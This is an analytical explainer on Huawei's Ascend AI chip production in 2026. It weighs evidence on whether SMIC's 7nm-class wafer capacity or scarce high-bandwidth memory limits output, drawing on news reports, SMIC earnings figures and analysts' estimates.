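# SMIC's manufacturing capacity and Huawei's Ascend chip output in 2026

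## The May 2026 reports and how an Ascend chip is made

Ascend is Huawei's line of processors for AI data centres. Huawei, a telecoms and electronics group, designs the chips, and Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest contract chipmaker, makes most of them. On 1 May 2026, the *Financial Times* reported in *Huawei’s AI chip sales surge as Nvidia stalls in China* that Huawei expected about $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, based on existing orders. The same month, Tom's Hardware reported in *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* that the buyers were Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, three of China's largest internet companies, and that Chinese chip plants could barely keep up.

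Huawei has more orders than chips, and analysts disagree about why. Some point to SMIC, which may be unable to make enough working processors on its most advanced lines. Others point to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor, which Chinese firms have only begun to produce in quantity. The cause greatly affects how much of the $12 billion Huawei can collect in 2026.

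### Where the numbers come from

Neither Huawei nor SMIC publishes Ascend volumes, so most of the figures come from unnamed sources. The Financial Times attributed its account to two people with knowledge of the matter, and Huawei did not respond to its request for comment. The newspaper named no customers, but Liu, in *DeepSeek’s New AI Model Will Be a Victory for Huawei*, cited five people with direct knowledge of bulk orders from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, totaling hundreds of thousands of units. The three companies wanted the chips to run V4, a language model that the Chinese lab DeepSeek released in April 2026. The Deep Dive, in *Huawei Eyes $12 Billion in AI Chip Revenue*, put ByteDance's commitment alone at more than $5.6 billion, almost half the total, but gave no source for that figure, so it deserves little weight.

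The $12 billion is a projection from orders, and Huawei earns the money only when it delivers. The two people also told the Financial Times that the forecast could rise if production grew faster than Huawei projected, which suggests Huawei already had buyers for more chips than it expected to be able to make. If so, the forecast reflects how many chips Huawei planned to make, and the main thing to check is whether it can make that many.

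Analysts supplied the market figures. Morgan Stanley put 2026 sales of AI chips by Chinese suppliers at about $21 billion, which would give Huawei a little over half. The line about plants barely keeping up was Tom's Hardware's own summary of SMIC's limits. It was among the less well-supported claims in May, but the evidence for it is now much stronger. In September 2026 Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, told journalists at the company's annual conference that Huawei was supplying as many Ascends as could be produced and wanted its suppliers to expand faster. Huxiu's *华为轮值董事长：晟腾中国份额已超英伟达，当前瓶颈是供货* (2026) printed the exchange, in which a journalist asked Xu which production steps were holding output back. Xu did not name one, but said that China's bottlenecks were basically the same as the world's, and that makers of optical modules and memory could charge high prices because both goods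 were so scarce. Xu expected global supply to catch up with demand around 2029, and China's perhaps somewhat later.

US export controls leave Huawei dependent on SMIC, and Huawei's customers dependent on Huawei. The controls bar Chinese chipmakers from buying the most advanced production equipment (Fortune, 2025), most importantly the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest circuit patterns. SMIC has to use older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and repeat the exposures, which has taken it as far as "7nm-class" processes, a label for a manufacturing generation rather than a physical measurement. Huawei also cannot legally send its designs to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that leads the industry. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, counted more than 2.9 million pieces of Ascend silicon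 that Huawei obtained from TSMC in breach of the controls, and expected that stock to run out by about mid-2026. Washington has banned exports of Nvidia's H100 to China since 2022. In 2026 it licensed the newer H200 on condition that Chinese buyers use it inside China, but Beijing told those buyers to keep Nvidia chips for their operations abroad, and Nvidia had shipped none by May. Chinese companies can also buy from smaller domestic designers such as Cambricon, but Cambricon needs SMIC's wafers too.

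### From wafer to finished unit

An Ascend chip starts as part of a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 mm across. SMIC builds circuits on the wafer layer by layer. For each layer, it coats the surface with light-sensitive material, projects a pattern onto it, and etches away or deposits material along the pattern. SMIC may need several exposures to print a fine layer that an EUV machine could print in one, and each exposure takes machine time and has to line up with the last. Chipmakers measure a plant's capacity in wafers per month. SMIC makes the newest Ascends on its N+3 process, the successor to N+2. Both processes belong to the 7nm class.

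A finished wafer carries a grid of identical dies, rectangular pieces of silicon that each hold a complete circuit. Technicians test the dies, mark the failures and saw the wafer apart. The yield is the share of dies that work. Defects are spread roughly evenly across a wafer, so a large die is more likely to contain one than a small die. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, thinks this is why Huawei shrank its compute dies between generations, from two of about 665 mm² each to two of about 400 mm² each.

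A compute die does the arithmetic but needs memory close by to supply it with data. The rate at which data can move between them, called the memory bandwidth, often determines the speed of the whole chip. HBM provides high bandwidth by connecting a stack of memory dies to the compute die through thousands of tiny wires. A packaging plant mounts the compute dies and the memory side by side on an interposer, usually a slice of silicon that contains dense copper wiring and no computing circuits, and then encloses and tests the assembly.

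A packaged chip that passes the last test is a unit, which Huawei sells on a card or in a server. Packaging has its own yield, and a failure can ruin two good dies and the memory mounted next to them. In a September 2025 story that Gulf News published as *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, Bloomberg's sources named the difficulty of joining two dies as one reason for Huawei's persistent shortages.

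According to Tom's Hardware, JP Morgan's analysts estimated that SMIC takes around eight months to turn a new wafer into packaged Ascend chips, against about three months for comparable processes at TSMC. At that pace, a wafer started in May 2026 would yield finished chips in January 2027.

Each current Ascend needs two working compute dies, one set of memory and a place on a packaging line. The scarcest of these sets the output:

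*finished units = packaging yield × the smallest of (working dies ÷ 2, sets of memory, packaging slots)*

If Huawei has working dies for 1.5 million units but memory for only 800,000, it can package at most 800,000, and more wafers from SMIC would not raise output until more memory arrived. If the numbers were reversed, the extra memory would go unused. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for about 1 million units of the 910C, Huawei's flagship at the time, and almost half a million of its single-die predecessor, the 910B. They forecast only 805,000 finished Ascends that year because they thought there was not enough HBM for the rest.

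The rule has to account for stockpiles of dies and memory. Huawei could build units in 2025 from TSMC silicon and Korean memory it had acquired earlier, so its output in a single year can exceed what its suppliers made that year. The rule also has to be applied to each model separately, since Huawei's models do not all use the same memory.

### The 910C, the 950PR and the 950DT

The 910C is the older flagship. TrendForce's *Huawei Unveils Ascend 950 with In-House HBM in 2026* (2025) reports that it went into mass production in the first quarter of 2025 and joins two 910B dies in one package, and puts its performance at roughly 80% of an Nvidia H100's. The 910C has 128 GB of HBM. Huawei sells many 910Cs in "supernodes", groups of up to 384 chips with links fast enough for them to work as one computer.

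The 950 series consists of two newer chips, the 950PR and the 950DT. In the speech that introduced them, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Xu (2025) explained that they use the same compute die with different memory. The 950PR is for inference (running trained models), particularly the stage in which a model reads its prompt. That stage takes a lot of arithmetic but comparatively little memory traffic, so the chip needs only 1.6 terabytes per second of bandwidth, half of what the 910C has. The 950DT is for training models and generating text, and has 144 GB of faster memory at 4 terabytes per second.

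Accounts differ on what memory the 950PR contains. Xu called it Huawei's own low-cost HBM. In a Reuters story of 27 March 2026, carried by RTHK as *Huawei ascends in chip stakes with giant orders* (2026), sources described it as traditional DDR, the ordinary kind found in servers, and also mentioned a more expensive version with HBM. Epoch AI examined a purported photograph of the chip and concluded that the memory modules sit too far from the compute dies to be HBM. It guesses that they are something close to LPDDR, the low-power memory in phones and laptops. Ordinary memory of some kind looks more likely. If so, an HBM shortage would hold back the 950DT and the 910C but have little effect on the 950PR. A shortage of SMIC wafers would hold back both the 950PR and the 950DT, because they share a die.

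Huawei planned to release the 950PR in the first quarter of 2026 and the 950DT in the fourth. The 950PR was roughly on schedule. Customers received samples in January, and the Financial Times reported that mass production began in March. Reuters's sources said it was due in April and expected full shipments only from the second half of the year. In September Xu said the volume of 950PRs on the market so far was not very large. That is as consistent with a shortfall as with a production ramp that puts most deliveries in the last quarter.

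The 950DT is running later. Xu told the same journalists that supernodes built on it were still in testing and that volume supply should begin at the end of 2026 or early in 2027, Huxiu reported. In September, Huawei announced that Ascend 950 supernodes had entered commercial use, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). Huawei also planned to start selling computing time on 950 clusters in China on 30 September and in other countries on 30 November, TechNode reported in *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026). The systems already in commercial use most likely contain 950PRs, which would be consistent with Xu's remarks. Either way, the 950DT can add only a little to deliveries in 2026.

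### Targets, estimates and counts

Published figures for Ascend output are of several kinds. Some are Huawei's internal targets, which reporters learned from unnamed people. Others are outside analysts' estimates based on supplies of silicon and memory. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, instead assumed a deliberately generous 2 million chips in 2026 to argue that Huawei would fall far behind Nvidia even at that output. Some figures also count dies rather than units.

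| Source | Period | Figure | What it counts | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 2025 | 805,000, including 653,000 910Cs | units | estimate |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 2025 | 800,000 | units | estimate |
| Bloomberg in Gulf News, September 2025 | 2025 | about 300,000 910Cs | units | Huawei's plan, unnamed sources |
| Bloomberg in Gulf News, September 2025 | 2025 | up to 1 million | dies, including stock | Huawei's projection, unnamed sources |
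| Bloomberg in Gulf News, September 2025 | 2026 | 600,000 910Cs | units | target, unnamed sources |
| Bloomberg in Gulf News, September 2025 | 2026 | up to 1.6 million | dies, including stock | target, unnamed sources |
| Reuters in RTHK, March 2026 | 2026 | 750,000 950PRs | units | target, unnamed sources |
| Wall Street Journal, as cited by Epoch AI | 2026 | 1.5 million | units | Huawei's expectation |
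| Epoch AI, 2026 | 2026 | 1.5 million (median) | units | estimate |
| Council on Foreign Relations | 2026 | 2 million | units | deliberately high assumption |
| TechNode, September 2026 | up to September 2026 | more than 1,000 910C supernodes | systems of up to 384 units | Huawei's statement |

The figures for 2025 conflict more than they seem to. If the Ascends in Patel and colleagues' estimate that were not 910Cs were single-die 910Bs, the 805,000 units would have used about 1.46 million dies. Bloomberg's sources allowed for at most 1 million dies, including stock, and fewer than half as many 910Cs as Patel and colleagues estimated. Patel and colleagues rejected a lower figure of 200,000 Ascends as far off. Epoch AI's estimate of 800,000 is close to theirs, but it may not be fully independent because Epoch AI relies on SemiAnalysis for some of its data on memory supply.

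Bloomberg's figure of 1.6 million dies for 2026 equals 700,000 units. Its sources described 600,000 910Cs with two dies each and 100,000 units of a later chip with four. The Wall Street Journal's figure of 1.5 million counts units, so the two figures aren't comparable. The two chip types in Bloomberg's figure account for all 1.6 million dies, which excludes the 950PR, whose target of 750,000 units needs 1.5 million smaller dies. Huawei's plan evidently changed between September 2025 and March 2026, so the two targets can't be added together.

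Epoch AI noted that its median of 1.5 million units for 2026 closely matched the Wall Street Journal's figure. The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because half of Epoch AI's total is the 750,000 target for the 950PR, which it adopted unchanged. The rest is 430,000 910Cs, using stockpiled and smuggled memory, and 320,000 950DTs. The 950DT number looks high after Xu's remarks in September, unless Huawei is stockpiling chips before delivery.

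The nearest thing to a count since September 2026 is Huawei's statement that more than 1,000 supernodes had been deployed. At 384 chips each, 1,000 supernodes would hold 384,000 910Cs. A year earlier Xu had put the number deployed at more than 300, so customers installed roughly 700 in twelve months, with up to about 270,000 chips. Both chip totals are rough, since the actual number of supernodes could be well above 1,000 and some may have fewer than 384 chips. The totals also leave out every 910C that Huawei sold in an ordinary server, so even the high estimates for 2025 could be right.

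## The case that SMIC's wafers are the limit

Once Huawei has used up its TSMC silicon, every compute die in an Ascend has to come from SMIC's 7nm-class lines. People who blame wafers for the shortage start from that dependence. In *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, a July commentary for the Taiwanese trade publication DIGITIMES, Liang and Li (2026) argue that SMIC's small 7nm-class capacity constrains China's attempt to replace Nvidia more immediately than design ability does. Many Chinese firms can design an AI processor, and 15 of them want wafers from the same lines.

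The argument is stronger because Huawei has had more ways around a shortage of memory than around a shortage of compute dies. It has stockpiled and smuggled HBM to draw on, and the 950PR apparently does without it, but the only known alternative to SMIC for compute dies was the TSMC silicon. James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, called SMIC China's only 7nm-class foundry (a company that makes chips to other firms' designs) and argued that US sanctions had given it a captive AI market.

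Liang and Li compare wafers with design ability as possible limits, but the main alternative to the wafer explanation is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Their comparison could be correct even if HBM runs out before wafers do.

The other gap in the argument is that a wafer shortage for China's AI chips in general may not be a shortage for Ascend. If SMIC serves Huawei first, the shortage falls mostly on Cambricon and the other designers in the queue. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said on an August earnings call that the company honours strategic, long-term commitments first and does not drop committed partners for newcomers who offer more money, according to an investor site's transcript (Dolphin Research, *SMIC (Trans): Price hikes lift GPM, depreciation still a drag*, 2026). Zhao named no customers, but Huawei is presumably one of those partners. The queue is therefore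 good evidence that 7nm-class wafers are scarce in China, but weaker evidence that Huawei gets too few of them.

### SMIC's record year

SMIC's 2026 results seem to fit well with the view that its wafers are the limit. SMIC (2026) reported second-quarter revenue of $3.006 billion, up 36% from a year earlier and its first quarter above $3 billion. Third-quarter revenue, announced in November, was $3.19 billion, according to *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026), by the finance desk of the Chinese portal Phoenix (凤凰网财经). Both quarters beat SMIC's own forecasts.

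The first two columns of the table below come from SMIC, and the third comes from 凤凰网财经. SMIC counts wafers in "8-inch equivalents", which convert its 300 mm wafers into 200 mm ones. A 300 mm wafer has 2.25 times the area of a 200 mm wafer.

| | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $2.51 billion | $3.01 billion | $3.19 billion |
| Gross margin | 20.1% | 25.3% | 29.9% |
| Utilisation, whole company | 93.1% | 93.7% | 97.3% |
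| Monthly capacity, 8-inch equivalents | 1,078,250 | 1,096,500 | 1,116,800 |
| Wafers shipped, 8-inch equivalents | 2.51 million | 2.87 million | 3.03 million |
| Smartphones, share of wafer revenue | 18.9% | 16.9% | 14.3% |
| Computers and tablets, share of wafer revenue | 13.6% | 15.6% | 18.3% |
| Industrial and automotive, share of wafer revenue | 14.0% | 16.5% | 19.3% |

SMIC defines utilisation as a quarter's wafer output divided by its estimated capacity for that quarter. Zhao said in August that SMIC aims for about 95%, because it keeps about 5% of capacity for research and development. By that standard, 93.7% is nearly full and 97.3% is above the target. The third-quarter jump came from urgent orders, which led SMIC to slow its engineering and research wafers, according to *AI拉动中芯、华虹业绩，四季度量价齐升趋势有望延续* (2026), a report on the November earnings call by the business news outlet Yicai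 (第一财经).

SMIC also raised prices. James reported that it told customers to expect "fairer pricing". On the August call, Zhao said price talks had begun around February and varied by segment. SMIC sought higher prices where capacity was tightest, but not for smartphone chips or display drivers. It fixes a wafer's price when production starts, so many of the wafers it shipped in the second quarter were sold at old prices. The average price still rose 5.7% that quarter, partly because SMIC sold a different mix of products, and another 1.8% in the third. Zhao expected to keep negotiating prices where capacity was full and supply was short.

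Some of Zhao's remarks about AI support the wafer view more directly. In August Zhao listed AI, computing and data centres among the undersupplied areas, and said AI was raising demand for both advanced computing chips and mature power circuits. (Dolphin Research's transcript garbles a few dates, so its exact wording may be unreliable.) In November Zhao said that many customers who needed computing resources still faced shortages and that the AI chip supply chain would stay tight through 2027 (Pan and Baptista, 2026, *SMIC says AI chip supply chain will remain tight through 2027*, Reuters).

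Zhao also expected the memory shortage to end first. Ma (2026), in *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, reported a forecast that AI memory supply will roughly meet demand after mid-2028, while computing power and related chips may stay scarce. That would make chipmaking capacity the longer-lasting problem. But the forecast is weak evidence of whether memory or chipmaking capacity is scarcer in 2026, and Zhao's company sells wafers, so it benefits if customers believe they should reserve capacity early.

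### Which of SMIC's lines are full

None of the published figures is specific to 7nm. SMIC breaks down its revenue by region, service, application and wafer size, but not by process generation. The 93.7% figure is an average across everything the company makes, from power chips on 200 mm wafers to Ascend dies.

The advanced lines are too small a part of SMIC for that average to reveal much about them. Total capacity in the second quarter was equivalent to about 487,000 of the 300 mm wafers a month. Suppose, purely for illustration, that advanced lines make up a tenth of it. If they ran at 100%, the rest of SMIC would need to average 93.0% to give the published figure. If they ran at only 60%, the rest would need to average 97.4%. Both are believable, so 93.7% is compatible with 7nm-class lines that are completely full and with lines that stand idle two-fifths of the time. (The second case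 seems unlikely given the queue of designers, but in that case the queue is doing the work in the argument and the utilisation figure adds almost nothing.)

Hua Hong, China's other large foundry, had even higher utilisation than SMIC, at almost 103% in the second quarter, according to Yicai Global's *China's SMIC, Hua Hong Post Triple-Digit Profit Gains for Second Quarter*, and 102.9% in the third. Hua Hong's management attributed the demand to AI too, and said customers increasingly wanted microcontrollers, flash memory, power management chips and power devices. If James is right that SMIC is the only 7nm-class foundry in China, Hua Hong filled its plants without making any 7nm-class wafers. SMIC could also have filled most of its plants with other wafers.

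Zhao's explanation of the third quarter suggests that this is largely what happened. 格隆汇's *中芯国际赵海军：Q3客户对人工智能配套芯片需求超过公司预期* (2026), a short item from a Chinese financial news service, reports that revenue beat the forecast because demand grew unexpectedly fast for BCD (a manufacturing process for power and analogue chips), specialty memory and control chips. Zhao called these 配套芯片, "supporting chips" for AI. Ma's English wording is "AI-related chips", which a reader could easily take to include processors like Ascend.

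Data centres need huge numbers of supporting chips, which do jobs such as converting the processor's power supply and sending data through optical links. Zhao said in August that one rack with 72 AI processors can require more than 16,000 power components. Many supporting chips are made on mature processes. Gasgoo's *SMIC Q2 China Revenue Surges 22%!* (2026) described a surge in demand for mature-process chips for server power management and industrial control. AI demand can therefore give SMIC a record quarter even if its output of Ascend dies hardly changes.

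SMIC's shifts of capacity between products also look mostly irrelevant to Ascend. The company said in August that it would "flexibly allocate existing capacity" to ease shortages. One of Zhao's examples was moving capacity from display drivers to NOR flash, memory that typically holds a device's start-up code. According to 第一财经, SMIC planned in November to use the capacity it was freeing up for specialty memory and BCD. Such moves help Huawei only if the freed machines can make 7nm-class wafers, and Zhao gave no sign that they could.

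Shipment growth is also a poor guide to how much more SMIC can make. Shipments rose 14.4% in the second quarter, when capacity rose by only 1.7%. Zhao explained that customers urgently needed wafers, so SMIC sped up those near the end of production and slowed the start of some new ones. Newly qualified production lines also helped. But some of the quarter's growth meant fewer deliveries later, and Zhao said in August that there was less room to repeat it.

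One line in SMIC's accounts could conceivably show Ascend production. SMIC has no category for data centres, and an AI processor would fit best under "computers and tablets". Revenue from that category, calculated by multiplying its share by SMIC's wafer revenue, grew from about $320 million in the first quarter to about $560 million in the third. This growth is not clear evidence that SMIC has started making the 950 in volume, because some of it may come from supporting chips. When an analyst asked in August how much of the growth in computers and industrial chips came from supporting chips, Zhao could not say, because SMIC had historically filed them under industrial products or edge computing. Zhao said SMIC might report supporting chips separately in coming quarters. That would make the computer figure a little more informative, although it would still mix AI processors with ordinary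 computer chips.

Ascend is probably a small part of SMIC's business. SMIC's revenue for the first three quarters and its forecast for the fourth add up to about $12 billion for 2026, almost exactly what Huawei expects in revenue from AI chips alone. Huawei's $12 billion has to cover memory, packaging and Huawei's profit, so only a fraction of it can go to SMIC for wafers.

### A successor with less computing power

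In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire argues from the chips' specifications instead. On Huawei's roadmap, both the 950PR and the 950DT have lower total processing performance than the 910C. This measure, which US export rules use, multiplies a chip's arithmetic speed by the bit length of the numbers it works on. McGuire thinks the drop could indicate that SMIC and other Chinese plants are struggling to make powerful AI chips at scale, and even that TSMC made all or the vast majority of the 910B and 910C dies. If so, SMIC has little experience making large AI dies in volume, and Huawei has to start relying on it in 2026.

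A simpler explanation is that Huawei chose a smaller die. Epoch AI estimates that a 950 contains about 40% less compute silicon than a 910C, so it would normally do less arithmetic on a process of the same class, even if SMIC made every die perfectly.

Total processing performance doesn't include memory bandwidth, so Huawei's change of memory does not explain the drop McGuire noticed. The 950DT has faster memory than the 910C but lower total processing performance.

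Epoch AI thinks Huawei chose a smaller die because of yield. If so, McGuire is partly right, and the weaker chip reflects real difficulty at SMIC. But a smaller die should also give SMIC more working chips per wafer, because more dies fit and a larger share of them should work. Huawei may have accepted a weaker chip in order to get more of them. The specifications are therefore decent evidence that SMIC limits how powerful each Ascend can be, but they give little reason to think that wafers limit how many Huawei can build.

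McGuire wrote after Washington decided in December 2025 to allow sales of the H200, and uses Huawei's difficulties to argue for keeping export controls. Since then, Huawei has put the 950PR into production roughly on schedule, which is some evidence against the bleakest reading of those difficulties. McGuire thinks SMIC is struggling but does not treat wafers as the only limit, and repeats a SemiAnalysis estimate that a shortage of HBM, rather than of dies, held back output of finished Ascend chips in 2025.

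### Sold-out chips

Customers want more Ascends than they can get. Liang (2026), in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*, reported on 28 August that the 910C had already sold out, even though domestic chips could not fully replace Nvidia's H200. That fits statements by the Financial Times's sources in May and Xu in September that supply is the problem. None of them identified which part ran short.

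For the 910C, several explanations fit the date. Huawei may have used up its TSMC dies, which Patel and colleagues expected to happen at about that time, and SMIC may have been unable to replace them, which would support the wafer view. Huawei may instead have run low on HBM. Or the 910C may have sold out because Huawei was replacing it and had moved SMIC's wafers to the 950 series. Even then, scarce wafers could have forced the choice, because with plenty of them Huawei could have kept making both.

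In September, Xu named memory and optical modules as scarce but did not mention foundries. This is weak evidence against the view that wafers are the limit, because SMIC was raising prices too and Huawei has little reason to complain in public about the foundry it depends on.

The 950PR is a better test of the wafer view, because an HBM shortage should have little effect on it. The modest volume that Xu described in September is probably the best single piece of evidence for that view, but a shortage of packaging capacity or ordinary memory could also explain it, as could production that was still ramping up. Deliveries in the fourth quarter and early 2027 will provide more evidence. If they stay well below the pace needed to meet the target of 750,000 units, while Huawei has enough ordinary memory and packaging, then a shortage of dies from SMIC is the most likely cause.

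## The case that memory is the limit

Some analysts think SMIC already makes more compute dies than Huawei can use because Huawei doesn't have enough HBM to go with them. If so, extra wafers would only add to the stock of unused dies. The analysts' case has changed considerably since they first made it in 2025, mainly because Huawei found a way to sell an Ascend that apparently needs no HBM.

### Why AI chips need HBM and who makes it

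A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip has to read the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, from memory again. Suppose the weights filled all 128 GB of a 910C's memory. At 3.2 terabytes per second, one full read takes 40 milliseconds, so a user would get at most 25 tokens per second, however fast the chip could calculate. The 950PR has as much memory but half the bandwidth, so a full read would take 80 milliseconds. Operators can serve many users with each read of the weights, but the chip must also reread stored data about each user's conversation. Reading a prompt takes less memory traffic per token because the chip processes many tokens in one pass.

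HBM is a stack of DRAM dies, often eight or twelve high. DRAM is the working memory in ordinary computers. Manufacturers grind the dies thin and connect them with metal that runs vertically through the stack. Small failure rates compound because one bad layer can ruin the whole stack. If each layer of an eight-layer stack succeeds 96% of the time, about 72% of stacks work, compared with about 27% if each layer succeeds 85% of the time.

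Three companies dominate the HBM market. South Korea's SK Hynix had 50% of global HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung had 33% and America's Micron had 18%, according to research cited in Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). China's best hope is ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker, with a tenth of global DRAM revenue. CXMT can make DRAM dies in huge numbers but has little experience of turning them into HBM.

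Huawei has therefore depended on Korean memory. TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart, found Samsung and SK Hynix components, including an older generation of HBM, in several 910Cs, according to Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025).

### The controls of December 2024 and the stockpile

Samsung used to sell HBM to Chinese customers, who passed it on to Huawei, according to Patel and colleagues. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved to stop such sales on 2 December 2024, when it announced new rules in *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024). The rules cover HBM that transfers more than 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimetre of its area, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS's December 5, 2024, Chip Controls*.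 They restrict exports to China as a whole, not just to blacklisted companies.

The Korean firms make most of the world's HBM, so the rules would have achieved little if they had covered only American products. The rules also apply to many stacks made outside the United States, as the law firm Covington & Burling explained in *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). A licence exception still allows some less advanced HBM under certain conditions, according to the government notice *New BIS License Type C71* (2024).

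Patel and colleagues wrote that the controls apply to anything more advanced than HBM2E, while Covington puts the threshold at HBM2, the generation before. Covington's version fits better with what Samsung did. Epoch AI believes that most of the memory Samsung sent to China was HBM2E. Samsung would have had little reason to rush it out before the deadline if it could have kept selling it afterwards.

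Samsung rushed to ship before the 31 December compliance deadline. Patel and colleagues estimate that it sent 7 million stacks to China in that month alone. They put its direct shipments at 11.4 million stacks, and China's total from all suppliers at 13 million. A 910C uses eight stacks, so 13 million is enough for about 1.6 million units. The controls cut off most of the legal supply, but only after Chinese firms had bought enough to supply Huawei for a year or more.

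### The forecast of September 2025

Patel and colleagues were the first to set out the memory view in full. They expected SMIC to stop being the bottleneck by the end of 2025, because Ascend would need only a modest share of SMIC's advanced wafers. They thought China would run out of foreign HBM around the same time. Huawei would then have to rely on CXMT, which they expected to make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs.

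They also estimated that Huawei could build more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if memory were not a constraint and every advanced die went into an Ascend, compared with 300,000 with the memory available. Even if SMIC made only a tenth as many dies as they estimated, it would still have more than enough to use all the available HBM.

Patel and colleagues also pointed to the 2025 trade talks, in which Beijing asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM but did not ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC. They took this as a sign that China also saw memory as the bottleneck. It is some evidence, but negotiators ask for what they think they can get as well as what they need most, and Washington was perhaps never going to give up EUV machines.

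The forecast was weakest on CXMT's output. Patel and colleagues thought CXMT could in principle make tens of millions of HBM stacks with less than half of its wafer capacity, but CXMT lacked the equipment to convert its DRAM lines to HBM. The forecast therefore depended on how quickly it could install that equipment and learn to use it, which is hard to predict from outside. Patel and colleagues said CXMT could beat their estimate if it stockpiled more tools or improved its yields.

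Their bigger mistake was to dismiss slower types of memory, including LPDDR, as unsuitable for leading language models and for running models at large scale. Ten days later, Huawei announced the 950PR.

Patel and colleagues also forecast that Huawei could not make even 1 million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM. Epoch AI's later median of 1.5 million units is consistent with this, because 510,000 of those units use foreign HBM, either smuggled or from the stockpile. Without them, Epoch AI's total would be 990,000.

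The match is mostly luck, because 750,000 of those 990,000 units are 950PRs, which Patel and colleagues did not foresee. The two estimates do agree about Chinese HBM. Patel and colleagues thought it would be enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips, and Epoch AI thinks it will be enough for 240,000. But this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch AI took its figures for CXMT's wafers from SemiAnalysis, where Patel and colleagues work, and its estimate is for chips that need four stacks each rather than eight.

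AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* gives a more optimistic forecast of about 7 million Chinese HBM dies in 2026, enough for some 600,000 chips. It assumes eight stacks per chip and a 70% yield. The 600,000 figure is correct only if "dies" means complete stacks, since 7 million single dies would make fewer than a million stacks. If so, the forecast before yield losses is 3.5 times the number of stacks Patel and colleagues expected.

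The yield assumption now looks far too high. In October 2026, Reuters reported that CXMT's yield on HBM3E, a newer generation, was only 20% to 30%. At that yield, 7 million stacks would be enough for about 175,000 to 260,000 chips, which is close to the other two estimates. (AI Frontiers was mainly forecasting HBM3, which should be easier to make, so the true yield may be somewhat better.)

### Epoch AI's model of 2026

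Epoch AI works out how much memory Huawei can get from each source, assigns it to the chips that can use it, and adds up the units. The last column below doubles Epoch's unit figures to count compute dies.

| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 | HBM per unit | Compute dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | ordinary memory, probably close to LPDDR | 750,000 | none | 1,500,000 |
| 910C | stockpiled Korean HBM, stretched by smuggling in 2025 | 430,000 | 128 GB | 860,000 |
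| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 96 GB | 480,000 |
| 950DT | smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 96 GB | 160,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | | 3,000,000 |

Epoch AI adopted Huawei's target for the 950PR after concluding that CXMT was making enough LPDDR memory by early 2026 to supply hundreds of thousands of chips.

Epoch AI's estimate for the 910C starts with the 13 million stacks, at 16 GB each. It assumes that 80% went to Huawei, which gives Huawei about 166 million GB. It then subtracts the roughly 122 million GB that Huawei had used by the end of 2025 to make about 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs, including the memory lost in the 20% of packages that it assumes fail. The remaining 45 million GB or so would be enough for 280,000 working 910Cs in 2026. Epoch AI adds 150,000 because it thinks some of the 910Cs built in 2025 used smuggled HBM, which left more of the stockpile for 2026.

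This figure depends heavily on Huawei's share of the stockpile. If Huawei got 60% of the stacks rather than 80%, the same calculation leaves enough stacks for only about 20,000 910Cs, before adding the 150,000.

Epoch AI's estimate also raises a problem for the memory view. If it is right, Huawei finished 2025 with enough HBM for 430,000 more 910Cs. Yet Patel and colleagues said a lack of HBM would limit Huawei to 805,000 Ascends that year. Huawei may have saved memory for 2026, knowing that it would be hard to replace, or the last deliveries may have come too late to use that year. But the leftover stock could also mean that something else, such as packaging or the supply of working dies, held back output in 2025.

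**The 950DT on Chinese HBM.** Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's estimate that CXMT will increase its HBM wafer starts from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month in 2026. It assumes that Huawei gets 75% of the resulting memory. It adds a tenth as much from XMC, a smaller Chinese manufacturer, and assumes that Huawei gets all of XMC's output.

Epoch AI then makes two adjustments for timing. It treats 30,000 wafers a month as the rate CXMT reaches at the end of 2026, not its average over the year. It also allows five months between starting an HBM wafer and finishing an Ascend, so only wafers started by about the end of July count towards 2026. Together, the adjustments reduce the estimate by a factor of four. A rough check gives a similar reduction. A full year at 30,000 a month would be 360,000 wafers. If CXMT instead increased output linearly, it would have started about 86,000 wafers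 between January and July, and the few it started in late 2025 bring the total to around 100,000.

The 240,000 figure also depends on which version of the 950DT Huawei builds. Epoch AI assumes a 96 GB version because CXMT is more likely to be able to make the shorter memory stacks that version needs. If Huawei put 144 GB in every unit, the same memory supply would be enough for only 160,000 units.

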